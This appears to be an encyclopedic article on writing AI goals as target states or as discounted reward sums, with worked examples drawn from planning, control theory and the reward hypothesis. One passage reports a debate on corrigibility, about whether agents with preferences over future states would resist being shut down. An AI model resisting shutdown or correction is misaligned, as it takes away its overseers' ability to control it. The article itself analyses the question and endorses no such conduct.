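# Goals as target states and goals as accumulated reward in the theory of AI agents

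## The two ways of writing down a goal

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and its goal is whatever makes some courses of action better for it than others. Researchers write goals down in two main ways. A goal can be a set of target states that the agent should bring about, such as a block being on the table or a room being at 20 degrees. It can also be to maximize the total of a number, called the reward, that the agent receives at every step. Planning research and much of control theory use target states, while reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, uses total reward.

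For a small task, the choice between the two forms is mostly a matter of convenience. It matters more for a capable agent that runs for a long time, because it can change our conclusions about what the agent does after it succeeds, whether it settles for a good enough result, how much power it has reason to gather, and whether it lets people switch it off. Many arguments in AI safety assume one form or the other, though not always explicitly.

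### States, actions and policies

Both forms use the same model of the world. A *state* is a full description of the agent's world at one moment. At each step the agent takes an *action*, and the present state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A sequence of states, or of actions and observations, is called a *trajectory* or *history*; the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses the two words interchangeably. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may depend on only the present state or on everything the agent has observed so far, and it may give probabilities for several actions instead of picking one.

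A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model with states, actions and transition probabilities in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe this as a restriction on the state, not on the process, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if a pump weakens with use, the state must include its hours of use.

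The textbook builds rewards into the MDP from the start, but goals are easier to compare if we leave rewards out at first. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does this with a "controlled Markov process", which is an MDP with no reward function and no discounting. The process describes how the world responds to actions without specifying a goal.

### The goals in their simplest form

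A *target-state goal* is to reach any state in a set G. Since actions can fail, a policy usually has only some probability of success, and the natural optimal policy is the one that maximizes it. Richens and colleagues write such a goal as a set of states together with a time condition: *Now*, *Next* (at the following step) or *Eventually* (at any future time). The set can also include the agent's own actions, and goals can be combined into sequences and alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. Its score is the probability that it does at least one of these. If the repair is hard, the robot does better to look for the engineer, and it gains nothing by doing both. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*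 (2026), keeps this form, with goals such as reaching either of two states and then going to a third.

A *reward-sum goal* gives the agent a number at each step, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The *return* of a trajectory is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and the agent's task is to maximise the expected return. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Sutton and Barto put forward a "reward hypothesis", on which everything people mean by goals and purposes fits this form.

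Engineers often use the two together. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, describes a goal as a set of constraints on one or several consecutive states. It then formalises the goal as a compact code paired with a function that measures progress towards it. This function is a reward function, and the learning algorithm maximises the total reward. The presence of a reward function in a system's code is therefore not enough alone to show which kind of goal its designers had in mind.

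### A robot and a tank

Suppose a robot tends a water tank that is either empty (E) or full (F). When the tank is empty, the robot can *fill* it, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. When the tank is full, the robot can *top up*, which always keeps it full, or *rest*, which lets it empty with probability 0.1 during that step. An operator can also switch the robot off. A full tank then empties with probability 0.1 per step, as it does when the robot rests, and an empty tank stays empty.

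| Present state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| E (empty, robot on) | fill | F with probability 0.9, E with probability 0.1 |
| F (full, robot on) | top up | F for certain |
| F (full, robot on) | rest | F with probability 0.9, E with probability 0.1 |
| Full, robot off | none | full with probability 0.9, empty with probability 0.1 |
| Empty, robot off | none | empty for certain |

Strictly, there are four states, because a full description of this world must include whether the robot is on. The last row of the table is an *absorbing state*, one that the world cannot leave. Theorists often use such a state to represent the end of a task, or shutdown.

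The robot's owner can attach either kind of goal to this world without changing the table. In the target-state version, G contains the states with a full tank, and the robot meets its goal the first time the tank is full, whatever happens to the water afterwards. This is an *achievement goal*, which ends once the agent reaches the target. A *maintenance goal* would instead require the robot to keep the tank full, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature.

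The reward-sum version gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with a full tank and 0 for every other step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Because the reward depends only on the tank, it continues after the operator switches the robot off, as long as the tank stays full.

Suppose the robot starts with an empty tank, fails to fill it, succeeds on the second try, and tops it up on the third step. On the fourth step it rests and the tank drains. The robot has met the achievement goal at the end of step two. The rewards are 0, 1, 1, 0, and with discounting they contribute 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 to the return. In a luckier run, the first attempt works and the tank stays full for three more steps. Both runs count equally as successes under the achievement goal, but the four steps of the second run contribute 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44, to the return.

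### Three questions that are easy to run together

The two tank goals differ in more than one respect, and it is possible to change each respect on its own.

A *utility function* ranks outcomes numerically, but an outcome may be a final state or a whole history. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses an MDP in which only the state at some final time has value. For the tank, such a goal might be "full at noon". Any two mornings that end with a full tank are then equally good, however many times it ran dry on the way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines a goal, without reference to reward, as a preference between histories or between probability distributions over them.

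Defining utility over histories is much more permissive. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any behaviour is consistent with having a utility function, because some utility function ranks the resulting history above every other. A robot that keeps filling the tank and letting it drain until it rusts could be perfectly maximising one of these functions. An argument that predicts behaviour from "the agent maximises utility" must therefore restrict what utility depends on, and "only the final state counts" is a strong restriction.

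The boundary between states and histories also depends on how much information a state includes. If the task ends the moment the tank fills, the final state shows whether the robot succeeded. If the task continues, the tank may be empty at the end, and only the history shows that it was once full, unless the designer adds a marker for "has been full" to the state. Boutilier and colleagues describe a similar approach for an office robot that must never let mail sit for more than ten minutes. The rule concerns history, but it becomes a rule about states once the state records how long the mail has been waiting, though this makes the model larger and clumsier.

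A goal over histories can be written as a sum of rewards only under certain assumptions about how value combines over time. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which an agent's choices amount to maximising expected utility, to whole trajectories. These axioms alone allow any ordering of the trajectories, since each trajectory is an independent item with its own number. Boutilier and colleagues make the further assumptions explicit by starting from a value for each complete history and adding two conditions. The value must come from the rewards and costs at the separate steps by a rule that stays the same throughout (time-separability), and that rule must be addition.

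Adding up a fixed reward for each step that a tank is full cannot capture every preference about the water supply. Suppose the owner wants the longest unbroken supply. Over eight steps, one robot leaves the tank empty for four and then keeps it full for four, while another alternates between full and empty, starting with full. The owner prefers the first robot's result, but without discounting the two robots earn the same total reward. With discounting, the alternating robot earns more because its full steps come earlier.

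The two approaches also tend to differ in whether the agent maximises. Researchers who use MDPs usually pose optimisation problems. AI planners, as Boutilier and colleagues note, have often settled for *satisficing*, which means choosing an option that meets a threshold instead of the best option. In classical planning, any plan that reaches the goal is as good as any other. Where actions can fail, a planner may look for the plan with the highest probability of success, or accept any plan above some level. For the empty tank, a plan that allows one attempt at filling succeeds with probability 0.9, two attempts give 0.99 and three give 0.999. A planner with a threshold of 0.95 can stop at two attempts, while one that maximises the probability always has a reason to allow another.

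An agent can maximise or satisfice with either kind of goal. The optimal agents of Richens and colleagues have target-state goals and maximise the chance of reaching them. Boutilier and colleagues allow for an agent with a reward-sum goal that accepts any policy with an acceptably high expected value. A satisficer also differs from an agent that is merely imperfect. Richens and colleagues call an agent "bounded" if its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, where δ is a permitted failure rate. This bound measures competence, so an agent that meets it may still be trying as hard as it can.

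Disagreements about advanced AI often depend on which of these things differs between the two sides' examples. One example is the debate over *corrigibility*. A corrigible agent lets itself be shut down or changed, without resisting or provoking it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, begins *Consequentialism & corrigibility* by contrasting preferences over future states with other kinds of preference. He originally called the other kinds "preferences over trajectories", but changed the wording because it confused commenters.

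In the comments on that post, Byrnes gives a plainer test. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between courses of action based on how the world will be after it has finished acting, and typically long after. Any other kind of preference lets the choice depend on what happens along the way. By this test, an agent that cares about the universe in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD still has preferences over future states, even though its utility function depends on more than one moment.

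One commenter objected that earlier technical work on corrigibility had never defined goals only over states. One paper defined its reward function over histories, another defined utility over triples of action, observation and action, and a third gave a reward at every step. Byrnes conceded that he had not read the first of these, but still thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected powerful AI to care purely about the long-term future. The disagreement was partly over different questions, since the commenter was discussing what a utility function takes as its input, and Byrnes was asking *when* the things an agent cares about happen, relative to its own actions. A utility function over histories can still depend only on what happens in the distant future.

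### Target states and success metrics

*Two Notions of a Goal*, by Paul de Font-Reaulx, draws a different distinction in nearly the same words. It separates *target states*, the states of the world that an agent's actions aim to achieve, from a *success metric*, the magnitude by which the agent represents how valuable a state is. An animal's target state might be eating an ice cream, and its success metric the value that a biological reward signal conveys when it eats one. In reinforcement learning, the policy an agent has learned determines its target states, while the reward function supplies its success metric. De Font-Reaulx later clarified that "success" means success from the agent's point of view, so the metric is the number the agent maximises, regardless of what its designers wanted.

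On this account, learning connects the two. An agent tries to increase the metric, learns which states tend to increase it, and comes to aim at those states. If training then stops, the targets stay fixed and the agent acts on them. An agent that never stops learning has to weigh its present targets against the chance of finding better ones, and de Font-Reaulx argues that it needs the metric to do so. He also suggests that people miss the distinction because utility functions in economics and desires in philosophy usually serve as both target and metric.

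De Font-Reaulx distinguishes two roles within one agent, the target and the metric, and both can appear whether the goal is formalised as a target state or as a sum of rewards. A tank robot with the achievement goal has a target, the full tank, and a metric, its estimated probability of reaching it. A tank robot with the reward-sum goal has a metric, the expected return, and its policy still steers towards a full tank. De Font-Reaulx's terms are useful for asking whether training produces systems that seek reward itself or systems that seek the things that earned it. If a trained robot cared about full tanks and was indifferent to its reward signal, full tanks would be its target in his sense, but we still wouldn't know whether its goal was to fill the tank once or to have it full for as many steps as possible.

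## Target states in planning and control theory

Planning and control engineering both use targets, but usually for different purposes. A planner looks for a course of action that will bring the world into a target state, while a controller keeps some quantity near a chosen value despite disturbances from its surroundings. The tank robot's achievement goal is typical of planning, and its maintenance goal is typical of control. Both fields also assign costs to what happens along the way, and the target alone then no longer determines what the machine will do.

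### Plans as sequences of actions

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a program that found plans for a robot that moved boxes and travelled between rooms. The program, whose name stands for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, represents the world as a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is at a" and "box 1 is at b". Every action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the robot can take it, a *delete list* of facts that may stop being true, and an *add list* of facts that become true. For example, to push a box from m to n, the robot and the box must both be at m. The push deletes those two facts and adds the facts that both are at n.

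Researchers now call the simplified version of this scheme classical planning. In the notation of Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, a state s is a set of facts, and an action a whose preconditions all belong to s leads to the state

(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. If a precondition is missing, the result is undefined. The goal is a set of facts too. A sequence of actions is a *plan* if it leads from the initial state to a state that contains every goal fact. The target set therefore includes every state in which the goal facts hold, whatever else is true there.

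One of Fikes and Nilsson's examples has a robot at a and three boxes at b, c and d. The goal is for all three boxes to be in the same place, and any place will do. STRIPS finds a plan with four steps:

| Step | Action | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go from a to c | robot at a | robot at c |
| 2 | push box 2 from c to b | robot at c, box 2 at c | robot at b, box 2 at b |
| 3 | go from b to d | robot at b | robot at d |
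| 4 | push box 3 from d to b | robot at d, box 3 at d | robot at b, box 3 at b |

Box 1 is at b throughout, because no action deletes that fact. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed explicit axioms for everything an action left unchanged, including the fact that boxes stay put when the robot walks. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in an earlier technical note also titled *STRIPS*, explain that their program avoids these axioms by listing only what an action changes and assuming that everything else persists.

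STRIPS finds a plan by reducing the difference between the present facts and the goal. It tries to prove the goal from those facts, and when the proof fails, it searches for an action whose add list would let the proof continue. The preconditions of that action become a new subgoal. In the example, pushing box 2 to b would help, but the robot must first be at c, so the program searches for a way to get the robot there.

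A plan can meet this definition of success and still include useless steps. Fikes and Nilsson also had STRIPS plan how a robot could turn on a light switch that was too high for it to reach. In the program's solution, the robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. The first climb is useless, and Fikes and Nilsson attribute it to how their search rules explore the possibilities. The plan still succeeds completely because the goal specifies only the state of the switch. Rani and colleagues define an *optimal* plan as the shortest one, which would rule out the extra climb, but this adds a preference about the steps to a goal that specified only the final state.

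The goal also leaves open whatever it does not specify. In the 1970 note, the robot has to get object B to place k and object C anywhere except place c. STRIPS first plans to push C to an unspecified place, and later sets that place to b because the robot has to go there next to fetch B. If the owner had wanted b kept clear, the goal would have had to include that.

### Reaching the target when actions can fail

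When the result of an action is uncertain, a fixed list of steps may not be enough, and the agent needs a policy that covers the possible outcomes. Besides maximising its chance of ever reaching the target, the agent can minimise the expected cost of getting there.

The problem of minimising the expected cost of reaching a target state is called the *stochastic shortest path* problem. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave it that name in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* and traced it to earlier work on intercepting a randomly moving target in the least expected time. If the state records the positions of both pursuer and target, the goal is a fixed set of states in which the two positions coincide, even though the target moves.

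In their version, every action has a cost, and the destination is an absorbing state with no further costs. A policy is *proper* if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every starting state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper one has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state. The lowest expected cost J(s) from each state s then satisfies the Bellman equation,

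J(s) = min over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)],

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For the tank, let each attempt at filling cost 1 and let the task end when the tank is full. An attempt fails with probability 0.1, so J(E) = 1 + 0.1 × J(E), which gives about 1.11 attempts on average.

Suppose the robot could use a worse pump that works one time in ten. It would need ten attempts on average but would also eventually fill the tank with probability 1. An agent that only maximises the probability of success is indifferent between the pumps, while one that minimises expected cost picks the better pump. Here both agents accept only policies that are certain to reach the goal, and the second agent chooses the one with the lowest expected cost.

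They can conflict when the world contains *dead ends*, states from which no policy can reach the target. The tank world has one, the state in which the tank is empty and the robot is off. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) also defines a dead end relative to a single policy. For example, a robot whose policy never takes it through doors can't reach any other room, though it could under a different policy.

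If every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end where costs keep accumulating, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to compare them. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two solutions, and its examples show why one would not suit every case. Someone who has forgotten about a concert in another city can hire a business jet, which is almost certain to arrive on time, or take a much cheaper flight with a connection that might fail. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper flight makes sense. For a team climbing Mount Everest, a dead end means death, and the climbers may treat its cost as infinite.

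For cases like the concert, Kolobov and colleagues assign a finite penalty D to failure. The agent can give up and incur D whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least D. Formally, they add an action that has cost D and leads directly to a goal state. For cases like Everest, they rank policies by their probability of success and break ties by expected cost over the successful runs.

A small example from the same paper shows how much the objectives can differ. From the starting state, a risky action costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. A safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a dead-end penalty of D = 4, the risky action also has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so an agent that minimises expected cost has no preference between certain success and a 50% chance of it. The agent prefers the risky action if the penalty is smaller and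 the safe action if it is larger.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that any such problem has a finite penalty above which minimising cost selects the same policies as putting probability first. They knew of no principled way to calculate this penalty in advance, but in their experiments on two sets of standard planning problems, 500 was always enough. Solving the problems with the penalty was also at least ten times faster than maximising the probability directly.

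A planner that puts the probability of success first will accept any extra cost for even the smallest gain in that probability. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* uses a compromise based on expected utility. Runs that reach the goal have priority over runs that don't, but the best policy need not be the one with the highest probability of success. This makes policies more complicated, because the best action can depend on the cost already incurred as well as the current state.

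### When to drop a goal

A planner stops when it has a plan, but an agent that acts for a long time must also decide when to stop trying. Programmers of such agents distinguish achievement goals from maintenance goals partly for this reason. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) contains the best-known rule for achievement goals. An agent has a *persistent goal* that p if it believes p is false now, wants p to be true later, and will keep wanting this until it believes that p is true or will never be true.

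Whether the agent drops its goal depends on its beliefs, which may be false. A robot filling a tank will drop its goal while the tank is still empty if a jammed gauge reads "full" or if it wrongly concludes that the pump is beyond repair.

An agent with a persistent goal may choose the lowest-cost way to reach it, but it cannot drop the goal because the cost is too high. It has no equivalent of the penalty D at which Kolobov and colleagues' agent gives up. Cohen and Levesque called this commitment fanatical and also defined a weaker form, in which the agent can drop the goal when it stops believing in some further condition. A robot fetching coffee for someone can then stop when it no longer believes the person wants any.

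This rule does not work for a maintenance goal, because believing that the tank is full gives the robot no reason to drop the goal. One alternative is to let the maintenance goal create a new achievement goal whenever its condition fails. The robot would then do nothing while the tank is full and fill it whenever it finds it empty. With the probabilities given earlier, the tank would be full on 90 per cent of steps in the long run. A robot that topped up the tank at every step would keep it full on every step after the first success. Both robots have the same target, but only the first waits for an error before acting.

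### Steering by error

A STRIPS plan is complete before the robot moves. If a box slips on the way, the plan contains no correction, and the robot needs some other way to detect the error. Detecting such errors is central to control theory.

An early and influential account of goals as target states came out of the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the present state and a goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that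 seeks its target has such a final condition, but a clock does not, even though it runs in an orderly way.

In *negative feedback*, the remaining error controls the behaviour, and signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise overshoot it. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal at some time, but not necessarily throughout. A frog striking at a fly moves too fast to correct its aim, so it acts much like a robot carrying out a fixed plan. Correcting course along the way, as a homing torpedo does, works better when the target moves.

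Feedback can also increase error. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard, and swings wider each time until it misses altogether. They compare this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

A heating system shows when this happens. The *set point* is the value at which a controller tries to hold a variable, here the temperature of a room. Let x be the gap between the temperature and the set point, and suppose that at each step the controller changes the temperature by K times the gap, in the direction that reduces it. The new gap is (1 − K)x. Starting from a gap of 4 degrees:

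| K | Gap at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | approaches the set point |
| 1.5 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5 | overshoots, but settles |
| 2.5 | 4, −6, 9, −13.5 | swings further away each time |

The system is *stable*, meaning the gap shrinks towards zero, when K is between 0 and 2. All three controllers have the same target and respond to the same error, but the last one drives the room away from that target.

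Stability in control serves much the same purpose as proper policies in planning, since both conditions exclude ways of acting that never get to the target. With K = 0.5, however, the gap keeps halving without reaching zero, so engineers require only that the state approach the target. Temperatures and positions also take infinitely many values, whereas the original theory of stochastic shortest paths dealt with finitely many states. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) extended the idea of a proper policy to infinite state spaces.

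### Holding a set point by minimising a sum

So far the value of K has come from nowhere. One standard way to choose it is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, which finds the controller that minimises a total cost. "Linear" means that the next state is a linear function of the present state and the control action, and "quadratic" means that the costs depend on squares. For the heated room, let u be the change that the controller makes to the temperature. The next gap is x + u, and the total cost is

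Σ (x² + r u²),

summed over all future steps. The number r is the price of effort compared with discomfort.

To solve this, suppose that the lowest total cost from a gap of x is Px² for some number P. The Bellman equation becomes

Px² = min over u of [x² + r u² + P(x + u)²].

The bracket is smallest at u = −Px/(r + P). Substituting this into the equation gives P² = P + r, and the formula for the best action simplifies to u = −x/P. The optimal controller therefore corrects a fixed fraction K = 1/P of the gap at every step. If r = 2, P = 2 and the controller closes half of the gap at each step. If the weight on effort is ten times as large, r = 20, P = 5 and the controller closes a fifth of the gap at each step.

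For a gap of 4 degrees and r = 2, the total cost is 2 × 4² = 32. Closing the whole gap at once would give a total cost of 48, with 16 for the initial discomfort and 32 for the effort.

This controller fits both descriptions of a goal. It has a target state, the set point, and holds the room there by negative feedback. It also minimises a cost summed over time, which is the same as maximising total reward if the reward at each step is minus the cost. The target does not determine this sum, so two engineers who agree on the right temperature but disagree on how heavily to penalise effort will build controllers that behave differently.

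The set point also differs from the destination of a shortest path. Both have zero cost, but the destination is absorbing, which means that the system is assumed to stay there once it arrives. A system at its set point can be disturbed again, as when someone opens a window in a heated room, and the regulator then has to correct the error. With random disturbances at every step, the undiscounted total cost grows without limit, so engineers minimise the average cost per step or discount future costs, as we'd expect for a maintenance goal that never ends.

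Minimising a summed cost does not guarantee that a system stays at its set point. For example, the tilt of a pole balanced on its end might double at every step unless a motor pushes back. If the designer penalises only the motor's effort, at u² per step, the optimal policy is to do nothing and let the pole fall, at a total cost of zero. Among the policies that keep the pole upright, the lowest cost is three times the square of the initial tilt. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's condition that improper policies must have infinite cost rules out problems of this sort. The designer can fix the problem by penalising the tilt as well, so that letting the pole fall has the highest cost.

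Another choice is *when* the cost of a gap applies. A *running cost* applies at every step, as in the regulator above. A *terminal cost* applies only to the final state. Suppose the controller has four steps to warm the room by 4 degrees, still pays 2u² for effort, and faces a very large penalty for any gap at the end, but no cost for a cold room before then. The best plan is to spread the effort evenly:

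| | Gap after steps 1 to 4 | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal cost on the gap | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 8 |
| Running cost on the gap (K = 0.5) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | about 10.6 |

The terminal-cost controller uses less effort and hits the set point almost exactly, but the room is colder most of the time. This controller resembles the tank robot with the goal "full at noon".

A terminal cost may also fail to make an agent finish if the agent can choose when to stop. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis discuss stopping problems in which the agent incurs a cost only when it stops, so an agent that never stops incurs no cost. To give it a reason to stop, the designer has to make the stopping cost negative, which amounts to a reward, and even then their main theorem doesn't cover the problem.

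### Target sets without a designer

In the examples so far, someone chose the target. Researchers in agent foundations, the study of what agents and goals are in general, have also tried to define a target from how a physical system behaves. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, called the *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

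By this definition, a building site is an optimising system if we count the builders as part of it. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections also qualifies, because it will still converge on the right answer if someone overwrites its estimate halfway through. A satellite does not qualify, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. A heated room is an optimising system with K = 0.5 but not with K = 2.5, even though both controllers have the same set point.

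The definition doesn't require an agent. A tree that grows back after someone cuts it down qualifies, though no part of it optimises the rest. Flint treats whether a system optimises and whether a small change could redirect it as separate questions. Altering a few memory cells can make a robot move a vase to a different place, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning allows a similar kind of redirection, because the policy takes its target as an input.

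A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley satisfies Flint's definition of an optimising system, and so do many other very simple systems. *Defining optimization* points out that most definitions of this kind count any system that settles into a stable state, whereas people care about optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. Flint answers that optimisation comes in degrees. A barrier across the valley would stop the ball, but a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The robot makes the system robust to many more disturbances, so the system optimises more strongly. This is a reasonable way to rank systems, but it means that calling something an optimising system tells us little until we know what kinds of disturbance it can overcome.

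The definition also fits some goals better than others. In one of Flint's examples, a person is trying to make money, and the target set consists of states with a high bank balance. Flint notes that the balance has no upper limit, so there is no fixed point, only a continuous gradient. If we defined the target as every balance above some threshold, the target set would not describe how the person goes on earning after passing it. A goal with no natural end is easier to express as a quantity to increase.

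*On Goal-Models* (2026) proposes that an intelligent agent's goal is a model of how it wants the world to be, of the same type as its model of how the world is, and that the agent steers from the current state towards the desired one. In the post's example, a rocket locked onto a target keeps checking and correcting its course, without working out how bad it would be to miss in each direction. A student who hopes to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer this way and must first choose between plans. The post suggests that even this choice may serve a further control process, in which people act to maintain a certain picture of themselves.

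This adds an informal control-theoretic view of agents, which the post itself describes as inchoate. Its main gap is the error signal, because feedback needs some measure of how far away the target is, or at least of which direction leads closer to it. The post aims to describe a distance between beliefs and goals, but it also says that an architect might find it very hard to score how far a given cathedral is from the ideal.

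The rocket is also weaker evidence against utility functions than it looks. The heating controller with K = 0.5 measures the gap and halves it, and it doesn't calculate the cost of a cold room either. An engineer may have arrived at that rule by minimising a sum of costs or by trying a few values of K until the room felt right, and the controller would behave the same in both cases.

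## Reward added up over time

In reinforcement learning, as with the regulator, a plain sum can be infinite when the task never ends. Researchers therefore use several versions of the reward sum, and the best policy can depend on which version they use.

### Three objectives

The *episodic* objective adds up rewards until the task ends, either after a fixed number of steps or when the world enters an absorbing state. The *discounted* objective is the return defined earlier. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, this return is finite even for a task that never ends. The *average-reward* objective divides the total over n steps by n and takes the limit as n grows.

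Suppose that a robot with an empty tank can sell the pump for a reward of 5 and receive nothing afterwards. It can also keep the pump, spend one step filling the tank, and then receive 1 at every step. (For simplicity, filling always works here.) The two streams of rewards are 5, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, …

| Objective | Sell the pump | Keep the pump | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic, four steps | 5 | 3 | sell |
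| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 5 | 9 | keep |
| Average reward | 0 | 1 | keep |

The better choice also depends on how the objective adds up reward. Over an episode of seven steps, keeping the pump earns a total of 6 and selling it earns 5. With a discount factor of 0.8 instead, selling is better, because keeping the pump is then worth only 4.

A one-time reward does not affect the long-run average, so selling the pump for 5 and giving it away both have an average reward of 0. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this fact to construct an ordering of policies that an ordinary reward sum can express but average reward cannot.

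### The Bellman equation

Because the return is a sum, it splits into the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards. If V(s) is the highest expected return from state s, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a, then

V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation again, with rewards in place of costs. If the original tank robot gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends with a full tank, and γ = 0.9, then topping up a full tank gives V(F) = 1 + 0.9 × V(F), so V(F) = 10. An empty tank has a value of about 9.89. Resting for a step with a full tank and then acting optimally is also worth about 9.89, which is less than 10, so the robot should top up.

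With 20 states and three actions, the equation lets us solve a system of 20 equations instead of comparing about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. There is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the present state, because the rewards already received are a constant that no later action can change. An owner who wants the longest unbroken water supply has no such equation over the tank's states alone, because whether the tank is worth keeping full also depends on how long the present run has lasted and how long the record is.

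Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that researchers have arguably chosen their assumptions about reward to keep this computation easy. It isn't always easy, though. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that nobody knows how to break the value function into reusable parts for a game as large as Zelda, where rewards are rare. It proposes dropping the reward function and working directly with goals and constraints. This objection is to reward as a tool for computation, so it could be right even if a reward function can express the game's goal perfectly.

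### The reward hypothesis as a theorem

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues try to determine exactly which goals this is true of. They start with preferences between probability distributions over histories and ask when a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, ranks policies as these preferences do.

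They cover all three objectives by letting the discount factor vary from step to step. A factor of 1 at every step gives the running total, a constant factor below 1 gives the discounted return, and a factor of 0 cuts off all later reward, as at the end of an episode. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected running total is at least as high. Without discounting, keeping the pump is ahead of selling it from the seventh step on. Selling it is also better than giving it away, even though the two have the same average reward.

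Four of their conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In the table, A, B and C are probability distributions over histories.

| Condition | Meaning | Goals it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent | Values with no common measure, such as justice and mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Circular preferences |
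| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better | Some limits on an expected quantity, such as average power use |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Outcomes so bad that no chance of them is acceptable |

These four conditions already give a utility u for each whole history. We could then define the reward for a step as the increase in utility from adding that step to the history so far. But this reward can depend on the entire history so far, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

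The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes the dependence on the past. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be A with that step placed in front. In terms of utility, the condition is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step first can therefore shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues express this purely as a preference between gambles. When γ(t) = 1, the agent must be indifferent between a fair coin flip over t·A and B and a fair coin flip over t·B and A. The extra step is equally likely in both gambles, so the agent must not mind which future the step delays, even if it much prefers one of them.

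The reward now follows in one line. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is the recursion behind the Bellman equation. The theorem also holds in the other direction, so a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions. Bowling and colleagues have published a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

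The preferences determine both the discount factor and the reward, except for the reward's scale. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal. If an engineer lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.8 to make learning easier, this also changes the goal of the robot with the pump, and the robot should now sell.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

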